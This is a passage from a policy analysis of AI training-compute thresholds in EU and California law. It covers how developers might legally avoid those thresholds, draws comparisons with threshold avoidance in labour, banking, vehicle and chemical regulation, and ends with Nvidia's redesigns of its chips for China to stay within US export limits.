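The European Commission accepts any method for estimating training compute that the developer believes to be accurate within 30 percent. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations may therefore have used slightly more than the threshold of 10^25 without breaking any rule. In effect the threshold is a band from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25, and anyone who checks whether models in Europe cluster just below the threshold has to allow for that.

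Developers must make their estimate before the main training run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. A developer therefore knows whether its model will cross it while there is still time to change the plan.

### Which computations belong in the count

The AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used in training. Under the European Commission's interpretation, a developer should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. It also includes the compute used to generate training text with a model, if the developer keeps that text private. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. A developer that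 merges existing models or starts from existing weights must add the compute that went into them.

The developer may leave out:

- the training of a larger model from which it distils a smaller one
- the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
- the generation of synthetic data that is open to the public
- experiments that only taught its staff something
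- safety tests and other evaluations.

The exclusion of safety tests is helpful, because a developer close to the threshold can test as much as it likes without crossing it.

California's law likewise counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, much as the FRONTIER Act would count substantial modifications.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines how developers could make a model more capable without adding much to the compute the law counts. One method is model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, saving an estimated 20 to 76 percent of the compute. The Commission's guidelines, published later that year, appear to address this, since developers must count the compute used to produce any weights they start from. But the guidelines expressly exclude the compute used to train the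 larger "teacher" model in distillation.

That omission could be large. In a joint article, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter give the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability while using 3 percent of the compute. Developers now distil models routinely, mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run, so a distilled model below a threshold is not in itself a sign that its developer is avoiding the rules.

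Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for compute savings of up to ten times when a developer reuses an earlier model. A distilled model that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train would then count as up to 2 × 10^25, and the European duties would apply. The drawback is that a company's legal duties would depend on a rough conversion factor. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the current estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings.

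The European exclusion may also be narrower than it looks. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats anything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make one model hard to separate from the next. If a distilled model counts as the same "model" as its teacher, the duties that apply to the teacher would also apply to it. That reading is uncertain because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

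Even a complete count would give every operation equal weight. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent. Epoch's best guess is that the reasoning training took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's original training, though OpenAI has not published the figures. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer, but Epoch judges that spending the same compute on more of the original training would have made almost no difference. A developer just below a compute threshold could therefore have a much more capable model than a developer just above it.

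### When another company modifies the model

Many companies adapt a model that someone else trained. Under the European guidelines, a company that adapts a model becomes a provider, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. For Llama 3.1 405B, one-third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more compute than a model trained from scratch needs to reach the systemic-risk threshold.

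Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that fixed thresholds apply if the company cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these as a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that becomes a provider by crossing the threshold has to document only its own changes. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, which gives it a strong reason to keep its modification small.

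Few companies that modify a model are likely to use close to a third of its original training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at about 1 percent of the original compute in most cases, and at about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Reinforcement learning can take more. DeepSeek spent about a fifth as much compute on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero as on the original training, according to Epoch AI, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent. A company could have made the same change to someone else's model and stayed below the one-third threshold.

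Pistillo and Villalobos would set the threshold at 15 percent, because fine-tuning produces a measurable gain in general performance at about 14.4 percent. That gain is only around 2 percent, so most of what a 15 percent rule covered would be minor. Their proposal concerned Biden's executive order, under which it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted. SB 1047 used fixed amounts instead. It would have covered a modified frontier model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

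California's current law has a different gap. *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. A company that uses little compute to modify another developer's frontier model does not seem to fit that definition, even if it removes the model's safeguards.

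### Why computation after release does not count

None of these totals includes the inference compute that customers use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European AI Act, Biden's revoked order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches duties to inference. The Commission does count inference compute when a developer uses a model to write private training data.

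One practical reason to leave out inference after release is that, unlike training compute, it depends on what each customer does. The same model may answer one question in a second and work on another for hours. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that the current thresholds are meant to regulate dangerous objects. If the law counted inference, it would have to regulate dangerous uses, which is much harder.

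The omission matters because extra computation when a model answers can make up for less training. By Ord's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and a customer then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute, which is four tenfold increases. Since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, the model would perform about as well as one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP. It would match models above the American thresholds, even though its training used a tenth of the compute that triggers the European one.

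Pistillo and Villalobos give similar figures for trading training compute against inference compute. A developer can usually cut training compute by a factor of about 100 by using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute. In mathematics and coding, the reduction can reach a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but only with at least 100,000 times more inference compute.

These are averages, and Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more computation doesn't help. Cost is another limit, because the customer pays for the extra inference every time. If an ordinary answer cost one cent to produce, one using 10,000 times the computation would cost $100. Hardly anyone would pay that for a routine email, but a criminal group looking for a way into a bank might. The gap therefore matters more for catastrophic misuse, where a few expensive runs could be enough, than for everyday errors.

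Ord wrote in early 2025, when reports suggested that larger training runs were bringing only modest gains. Leading models have since reached the scale that Sacks described, so developers evidently still find large training runs worthwhile, and inference has not yet made the thresholds irrelevant. Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to use a lot of inference. He concedes that this would make the law more complicated and its boundaries less clear.

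### Is an imperfect count good enough?

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Like the article in Transformer, they propose using it only as a first filter. Developers above the threshold would notify the regulator and test their models, and the results would determine the safeguards. A regulator could also demand precautions on the basis of compute alone, provided the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. Heim and Koessler judged the European Act and Biden's order largely consistent with this approach.

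They also think the threshold is hard to circumvent because, for a given architecture and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable and therefore less risky model. If that is right, *m* is below one for catastrophic harm, and avoidance cannot make the rule increase the harm it is meant to prevent.

The critics reject the condition that the training method stays the same. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, wrote in 2024 that the European threshold encourages developers to bring their models below it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". Heim and Koessler regard efficiency improvements as ordinary technical progress rather than circumvention. They expect this progress to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust.

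Heim and Koessler are more convincing about a developer that simply trains less, but the critics are right that distillation and inference can preserve an ability while the official total falls. Even then, the new model may be only as dangerous as the one it replaced. In Wachter's case *m* is about one, so by the break-even formula, regulation does not backfire.

Using compute as a filter should also limit avoidance, since a duty to notify and test is less burdensome than a ban or a long delay. However, a dangerous model below the threshold would not trigger the tests. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute, so the filter should still catch those models at first. It may catch fewer if the compute that the law counts comes to account for a smaller share of models' capabilities.

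A regulator can move the threshold, but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler would lower it if better methods made small models more dangerous, and raise it if large models turned out to be harmless or if cheaper compute brought too many small companies under the rules. The European Commission itself can change the threshold. California's legislators removed a similar power from SB 53 during its passage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The state's technology department can recommend changes each year, but only the legislature can make them.

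### Other ways to draw the line

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that most risks vary continuously, while any threshold divides developers into two groups. They recommend that lawmakers be able to replace the measure a threshold uses, as well as its numerical value. Each alternative measure blocks some forms of avoidance and makes others more attractive.

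| Trigger | Avoidance it blocks | Incentive it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative compute | Moving work from the main run to later training | Rely more on work outside the count |
| Compute, with power to designate | Stopping just below the line | Make the model look less capable |
| Revenue | Building a smaller model | Keep sales low, or postpone them |
| The developer as a whole | Shrinking or splitting up individual models | Leave risky work to separate or smaller companies |
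| Capability | Reaching the same ability with less compute | Test less, or aim for a low score |

**Cumulative compute.** Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only the compute used in the main training run. In their view, the research linking compute to performance concerns that stage, later training is comparatively small, and nobody can keep remeasuring a model each time a customer fine-tunes it. They also noted that improvements after the main run could have the same effect as increasing training compute five to twenty times. Epoch AI later found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for the main run. At that pace, later training soon becomes too large to ignore, although customers' fine-tuning is still hard to measure.

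**Designation and rebuttal.** The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model equivalent to the most advanced ones, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This makes stopping just short of the threshold less rewarding, as in the notch model. A provider above the threshold can submit test results, forecasts or details of the training to argue that its model is not among the most advanced. This makes the threshold less of a burden for the provider of a large but mediocre model, which might otherwise have been tempted to shrink it.

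The provider must comply with the duties while it makes its case. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a powerful model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, not as grounds for exemption. Both procedures depend on the model's capability, so a provider benefits if its model appears weak. A company below the threshold may hesitate to publish an impressive result, and a company above it may choose tests on which its model does badly. The Commission can withdraw an exemption granted on misleading information, but only if it discovers that the information was misleading.

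**Revenue.** If revenue alone triggered the duties, no developer would gain by training a smaller model. Under California's combined test, a developer can still gain that way, but it cannot avoid the heavier duties just by moving its sales to a subsidiary. The $500 million revenue test includes the revenue of affiliated companies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary.

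The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company could release a powerful model before the heavier duties apply. A company that is funded by investors, or that gives its model away, might stay below the threshold for years. Revenue indicates who can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million as they narrowed the bill, which exempted more small companies from the heavier duties, including any that could build powerful models.

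**The developer as a whole.** In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than individual models. The research-spending test in Anthropic's June framework takes this approach. Epoch AI also suggests regulating organisations, partly because regulators would not have to decide exactly which kinds of compute count.

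Under such a rule a company has no reason to replace a large model with a smaller one, because the same duties apply to both. California's law is only partly such a rule, because the safety framework it requires applies only to a large developer's frontier models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the law merely encourages developers to report serious incidents involving smaller models. A rule for the whole company could cover those models too, but it would add some paperwork for harmless products.

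A company-wide rule would prevent substitution inside the large laboratories more reliably than substitution in the market. An outsider that distilled or modified an open-weight model might spend too little to be covered, and customers who disliked the regulated firms' prices or delays could switch to it.

**Capability.** A capability trigger covers gains from efficiency, distillation and inference alike, because the duties depend on what the model can do, however the developer achieved it. An early draft of SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos cite, came close to this by also covering models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legislators dropped that clause, which would have required developers to predict a model's performance on common benchmarks.

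Heim and Koessler agree that capability is a better guide to risk, but it is much harder to measure, and developers learn the result too late to use it as a first filter. A trigger based on test results also gives developers an incentive not to find dangerous abilities, by running fewer tests or trying less hard to bring out the model's best performance. The law can remove part of that incentive by requiring tests regardless of the results. It then needs another way to decide who must run them, and Heim and Koessler would use compute.

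## Studies of thresholds in other regulated fields

Employment, securities, banking and environmental laws have used thresholds for decades, and economists have measured how firms respond to them. Many of these studies cover thousands of firms or products, so they can detect avoidance that would be hard to see among a few dozen AI models. The studies provide weaker evidence on whether avoidance left the public worse off than with no rule.

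### How a bunching study works

Nobody can observe how large a firm would have been without a law, so bunching studies estimate this from firms of other sizes. The researcher counts the firms of each size, fits a smooth curve to the counts well away from the law's size threshold, and extends the curve across it. If firms are avoiding the law, there are more firms than the curve predicts just below the threshold and fewer just above it.

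Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law applies to firms with 50 or more employees:

| Employees | Firms predicted by the curve | Firms observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44–46 | 120 | 122 | +2 |
| 47–49 | 110 | 150 | +40 |
| 50–52 | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| 53–55 | 92 | 80 | −12 |
| 56–58 | 85 | 85 | 0 |

About 42 firms seem to have stayed below 50 employees because of the law. The gap in firm sizes ends at 55 employees, so firms that wanted to be larger than that chose to comply. As in the notch model, a wider gap implies that the rule costs firms more.

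The result is only as accurate as the curve. If firms favour round numbers anyway, or if another law starts to apply at the same size, the researcher may attribute the result to the wrong cause.

### Firms that stay small

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Its duties then include setting up a works council and a health and safety committee, sharing profits with staff and reporting its employment contracts to the authorities. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied how these laws affect firm size using tax records, mainly those of about 200,000 manufacturing firms. The number of firms normally falls smoothly with size, following a power law. France had more firms with 46 to 49 employees than this pattern predicts, and fewer with 50 to about 58. About 12 percent of firms with exactly 49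 employees were the same size two years running, compared with 4 percent of those with 47.

Above 58 employees the smooth pattern resumed, but at a lower level, which suggests that the laws made every additional worker more expensive. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Firms avoided sizes between the threshold and about 1.2 times the threshold, close to the 1.26 times that the notch model gave for a $1 million compliance cost in AI.

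"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" estimates that French labour laws that apply to firms with 50 or more employees cost the economy 3.4 percent of GDP, but little of this comes from firms staying small to avoid them. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3 percent of GDP, nearly all of it from the expense of complying and only 0.02 percent from firms being the wrong size. The total is higher because minimum wages and union agreements keep French pay from falling, so the laws increase unemployment instead.

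These figures leave out benefits such as fewer workplace accidents. A firm that stops at 49 employees doesn't have to create a safety committee, but it wouldn't have had to without the law either. The threshold therefore reduced the law's safety benefits, but nothing in the study suggests that it caused more accidents.

Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn't always beautiful*, a summary by the same economists, reports that firms just below the threshold also had their staff work longer hours, hired more skilled people and invested more, and that some split into smaller companies. The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2021) describes research on more than 150,000 French firms, from which Philippe Aghion and two co-authors concluded that the 50-employee threshold stifled innovation among firms just below it.

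The excess of firms at 49 employees is clearer in tax filings than in payroll data. The two sources count employees differently, which may explain the discrepancy, but firms that understated their headcount to the tax office would produce the same pattern. Garicano and colleagues doubt that many did, since employers who lie risk heavy fines and prison. A bunching study can't by itself distinguish firms that stayed small from firms that reported fewer employees than they had.

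The methods companies use to avoid a threshold are better documented in American securities law. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to assess their company's financial controls and an outside auditor to check the assessment. The regulator repeatedly postponed this duty for companies whose public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders, had stayed below $75 million. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared these companies with others of similar size that had already crossed the threshold and could not easily regain the exemption. They then measured how the difference between the two groups changed after the law.

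Exempt companies became about 8.5 percentage points more likely to stay below $75 million in public float. They invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. The regulator measured public float on the last day of the second fiscal quarter, and in that quarter the companies also published more bad news and reported lower earnings, which would tend to depress their share price. The European Commission's power to designate AI models gives developers a similar reason to make their models look weak.

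Avoiding the threshold by forgoing good investments hurt shareholders, but this doesn't show that investors lost more than they gained overall. Gao and colleagues say their evidence doesn't settle whether exempting small firms benefits society. Companies had an incentive to stay under the threshold, though perhaps a modest one. The US Government Accountability Office found that compliance costs were 19 percent higher for companies without an exemption, but it warns that results from its sample of 96 can't be generalised.

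Banks face larger increases in regulation when they cross a size threshold. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a bank whose assets exceed $10 billion faces examinations by the consumer-finance regulator, limits on card fees and yearly stress tests (Liberty Street Economics, a New York Federal Reserve blog, 2016). In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and lending more slowly than other banks and charged higher rates.

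Borrowers bear a cost when banks lend less and charge more, but that doesn't make the banking system more dangerous. Bouwman and colleagues found that risk-weighted assets, which count riskier loans more heavily, also grew more slowly. If anything, that suggests less risk at these banks. Customers may have borrowed elsewhere, but the evidence doesn't show that total financial risk rose.

Many banks eventually crossed the threshold. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* describes banks that slowed their growth as they approached $10 billion and then sped up as they crossed it, mainly by acquiring other banks. Once a bank has to pay the fixed cost of compliance, it has a reason to spread that cost over a much larger business.

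### When avoidance creates a different harm

*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) uses a bunching analysis to show that carmakers in Japan made some cars heavier in response to a fuel-economy rule. The rule's targets fell in steps as weight rose, so a carmaker could qualify for an easier target by adding a little weight. One draft of the paper reports that 10 percent of vehicles clustered at these steps. According to E2e, a research group on energy use, the data cover ten years and two changes to the rules, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the rules from the weights carmakers would have chosen anyway.

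The extra weight is itself harmful, because a heavier car is more dangerous to other people in a crash. The same draft estimates the loss from such effects at $1,500 for each car whose weight changed, or $700 million a year, which implies about 470,000 cars. Another draft by Ito and Sallee estimates it at $200 for each car sold in Japan, or $1 billion a year, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

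This is stronger evidence for the critics than the French or American cases, because the rule made some products more dangerous. It still doesn't show that the rule did more harm than good. That would require comparing the added danger with the fuel the standard saved after allowing for the extra weight.

Rules that apply only to new products can do harm by keeping old ones in use. If stricter standards make new cars more expensive, more people want used cars, the price of used cars rises, and owners have less reason to scrap them. Economists call the resulting pollution the Gruenspecht effect. The Kleinman Center's *How Effective Are Vehicle Exhaust Standards?* notes that most American federal policies cover new vehicles and leave the oldest and dirtiest ones unregulated.

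*Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* uses American registration records and used-car prices to estimate that owners scrap about 7 percent fewer used cars when the cars' value rises by 10 percent. The pollution from these longer-lived cars offsets part of what the standard saves.

If old cars are much dirtier than new ones, drivers who keep them could cancel out the entire reduction in pollution from a new-car standard. Suppose a standard halves the pollution from new cars, and an old car pollutes five times as much as a new car would have without the standard. By the break-even formula, total pollution then rises if more than 11 percent of buyers keep their old car instead of buying a new one. The increase would not last, because old cars eventually wear out and their owners replace them with cleaner ones.

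Power stations last for decades, so the effects of exempting old ones can too. Congress tightened the emissions rules for new plants in 1977 but exempted existing ones. The exemption led operators to run old coal boilers more, keep them in service longer and let them emit at higher rates. This finding comes from comparing exempt boilers with regulated ones, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the rule. The exemption clearly made the law less effective, but total pollution could have been higher than with no law only if the extra emissions from old boilers exceeded the reductions at new ones.

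### Passing the test without meeting the standard

Carmakers can also improve a test result without improving the car. European rules and taxes rewarded low official carbon emission ratings, which came from laboratory tests. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared these ratings with fuel consumption on the road and found "startling increases in gaming".

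They also found that car buyers probably gained on balance. Gaming a test is cheaper than building a more efficient engine, and carmakers passed on enough of the saving in lower prices to outweigh the harm of misleading buyers. This calculation leaves out people affected by the carbon dioxide. The rule did less for the climate than the official ratings implied. It would have raised emissions only if lower prices or overstated ratings led people to buy more cars or drive more, by enough to outweigh any real improvements carmakers made.

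Volkswagen went further and broke the law, which in the terms used for AI thresholds is evasion rather than avoidance. Its software detected when a diesel car was being tested for emissions and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency.

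The fraud greatly increased pollution compared with honest compliance. The comparison with no rule is less clear, because without a limit Volkswagen could have left the controls weak all the time, even in the laboratory. The case shows that a company may design a product to recognise an official test. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, regulators investigated after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, took measurements in 2014. The researchers found high emissions when the cars were in use that the standard laboratory test had missed.

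### Replacing a known hazard with a less studied one

Chemistry provides the closest parallel to the worry that AI regulation leads firms to use less tested models. Manufacturers used bisphenol A (BPA) in plastics, food-can linings and till receipts until research linked it to hormonal and other health problems. Governments restricted it, especially in baby bottles, and many manufacturers switched to the closely related bisphenol S and bisphenol F. *Regrettable Substitutes and the Brain* calls the label "BPA-free" deceptive because it doesn't tell buyers that a similar chemical may have replaced BPA.

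Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed 32 studies of these two substitutes for bisphenol A. In most of those that examined hormonal activity, the substitutes acted like bisphenol A and were about as potent. Only seven studies included tests on living organisms, while the other 25 used cells or other laboratory preparations. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* gives an average estrogen-like potency of 1.07 for bisphenol F and 0.32 for bisphenol S, on a scale where bisphenol A is 1.

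These potencies don't measure total harm, because people may absorb different amounts of each chemical and each can affect the body in several ways. If they did, a complete switch to bisphenol F would raise harm by 7 percent, and a complete switch to bisphenol S would cut it by about two-thirds. *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects*, a literature review, concludes that bisphenol S is probably worse than bisphenol A for the reproductive system but less likely to cause a certain type of breast cancer, damage DNA or weaken the immune system.

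The restrictions therefore seem to have achieved much less than buyers of "BPA-free" products expected, and they may have increased some kinds of harm. Whether total harm rose is unknown, partly because the substitutes are still less well studied than BPA. A business that moved to an AI model that the rules don't cover could have the same difficulty, since the model may have no known problems only because it hasn't been tested.

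### Using less instead of switching

Firms may also respond to a rule by doing less of the regulated activity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, made collecting and keeping personal data more expensive. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares European firms with similar American ones, using seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider. After the law took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data and processed 15 percent less than they would have if they had followed the American trend.

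Demirer and colleagues point out that the GDPR has no minimum firm size, so firms could not avoid it by staying small. Their study therefore does not look for bunching below a threshold. Firms behaved as though data had become 22 percent more expensive, but their overall production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent because data was a small part of their spending.

Demirer and colleagues measured storage, computation and costs, not harm to privacy. Holding less personal data should, if anything, reduce the damage from leaks and misuse. Total use fell in this case, which the simple break-even formula doesn't account for, but the public also loses any benefit from the abandoned uses.

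### How far the comparison with AI holds

Compute thresholds share two features with the rules that firms avoided most visibly. First, firms can change what is measured without changing the danger by the same amount, as Japanese carmakers did with weight and chip designers have done with specifications to satisfy export limits. Second, several duties begin at once when the threshold is crossed. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line*, on American banking law, describes a single size threshold as objective and transparent, but warns that it can create distorting "cliff" effects.

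Regulators can make the jump in duties at a threshold smaller by adding the duties in stages. In 2019, American bank regulators replaced a single category for banks above $50 billion with four categories, each adding a smaller set of duties. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) found that banks bunched less under the new system. The American state laws on AI also have a second stage, a revenue tier, but it applies only to developers already above the compute threshold.

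Whether a firm's response to a threshold raises or lowers risk matters as much as how often firms respond that way. A Japanese carmaker that added weight to qualify for an easier target made its car more dangerous to others. A developer that cuts training compute usually makes its model less dangerous, at least for catastrophic misuse. A developer that keeps the capability through distillation or extra inference and skips the tests is closer to the bisphenol case.

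AI also changes much faster than French manufacturing. A firm can remain at 49 employees for years, but according to Epoch AI's figures, the compute used in the main training run grew four- to fivefold a year. Suppose a developer's preferred amount of compute is exactly at the threshold today and four times higher next year. In the notch model, with *b* at $100 million, staying below the threshold next year would cost it about $36 million in lost profit, far more than complying with a light rule. We expect such a developer to delay crossing for a while, as the banks did, and then train a much larger model. Developers of small, specialised models face less pressure to grow.

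Fast growth also makes avoidance harder to measure. The French study could use a power law because the distribution of firm sizes is fairly stable. The distribution of training compute shifts from year to year, so a curve fitted to earlier models may be a poor guide to what developers would have built without the law.

The small number of developers also makes avoidance hard to detect. If the smooth curve predicts four models in the band just below a threshold, chance alone will produce eight or more about 5 percent of the time. A researcher could therefore be confident of avoidance only if it roughly doubled the number of models in that band, and even then, two decisions at one company might account for half the excess.

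Finally, many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. When Garicano and colleagues raise the typical error in their simulated firm sizes from about 15 to 50 percent, the excess of firms below the threshold becomes almost impossible to see, although the firms' behaviour has not changed. If estimates of AI training compute are off by that much, a smooth distribution would be weak evidence that developers are not avoiding the law.

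## Chip export limits: products redesigned to fit a computing limit

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, is the clearest case of an AI company redesigning products to fit a limit on computing power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia has modified its chips more than once to stay within the limits. This kind of avoidance is much easier to see in chips than in training compute, because chip makers have to tell customers how fast their products are.

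### Slower links: the A800 and H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the first limits on October 7, 2022. The rule covered a chip only if it reached two limits at once, one for the speed of its arithmetic and one for the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* lists the second limit as 600 gigabytes a second. A company needed a licence to send a covered chip to China, and ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) notes that officials would normally refuse one.

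The second limit mattered because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results. If the links between them are slow, the chips are idle part of the time.

The bureau now expresses arithmetic speed as "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so its total is about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. But since the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could avoid it by slowing down the links, without reducing arithmetic speed.

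CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, confirms that Nvidia designed its chips for China to stay within the link-speed limit and that this was legal. The A800 was a modified A100, the chip before the H100, and the H800 was a modified H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at DeepSeek, which bought the H800, reports that the chip's links run at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The H800 kept the arithmetic that Chinese buyers needed most. It is slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for training AI.

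### Slower arithmetic: the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) concluded that some chips below its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The bureau then dropped the measure that Nvidia had designed around, as CSET points out. Arithmetic speed alone could now bring a chip under the rule, and the H800 was far over the limit.

That change alone would have let buyers get around the limit by ordering more small chips, each just under 4,800. The bureau therefore added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest controls apply to data-centre chips with a total of at least 4,800, or a total of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second tier covers totals from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and totals of at least 1,600 with a density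 of at least 3.2. Exporters could sell second-tier chips to China if they notified the bureau first and it didn't object within 25 days.

An 800-square-millimetre chip, about the size of the H100 and others in Nvidia's Hopper generation, would have a density of 5 if its total were 4,000, which would put it in the second tier. To escape both tiers, it would need a total just under 2,400, about 15 percent of the H100's. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just under that limit and was a much bigger downgrade than the H800.

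The new limits did not cover memory or link speed. Zhao and colleagues identify these as the main bottlenecks when a finished model generates text, so a chip with slow arithmetic could still be useful for running models, though much less useful for training them.

The rule also treated chips differently depending on whether their makers had designed or marketed them for data centres. Thea Kendler, a Commerce Department official, told exporters to check this first, in remarks reproduced by Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. If the maker had not, and the chip's total was under 4,800, these controls did not apply, whatever its density.

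### Licences, and sales that mostly didn't happen

According to Nvidia (2025), the government told the company on April 9, 2025 that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China too. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, but it could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips and orders it could no longer use. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the H20 had no other buyers (Observer, *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban*, 2025). He also ruled out another redesign, saying "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply" (PC Gamer, *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market*).

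Officials began issuing H20 licences in July 2025, but Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China that quarter. Licensed sales had reached only about $50 million by late October, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of Nvidia's quarterly filing.

President Trump then agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a Hopper chip that Nvidia had not slowed down for China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the terms that followed in January. Nvidia could ship no more than half as many chips to China as to American customers, outside laboratories had to test the chips, and chips that passed through the United States incurred a 25 percent tariff.

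This time Beijing seems to have been the main obstacle, because it restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November 2026, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2 percent of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments and gave no reason.

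| Date | What the American rule restricted | What Nvidia sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips with fast arithmetic and fast links | A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Chips with fast arithmetic, or slower ones with high density | H20, with much slower arithmetic |
| April 2025 | The H20, unless licensed | Almost no H20s |
| January 2026 | The H200 and similar chips, case by case | Some H200s, until shipments stopped |

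### What DeepSeek did with the H800

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. Zhao and colleagues report that the company worked around the slow links between chips by avoiding tensor parallelism, a method that splits single calculations across several chips and needs very fast links. It also gave each eight-chip machine eight fast network cards to make up for some of the lost speed.

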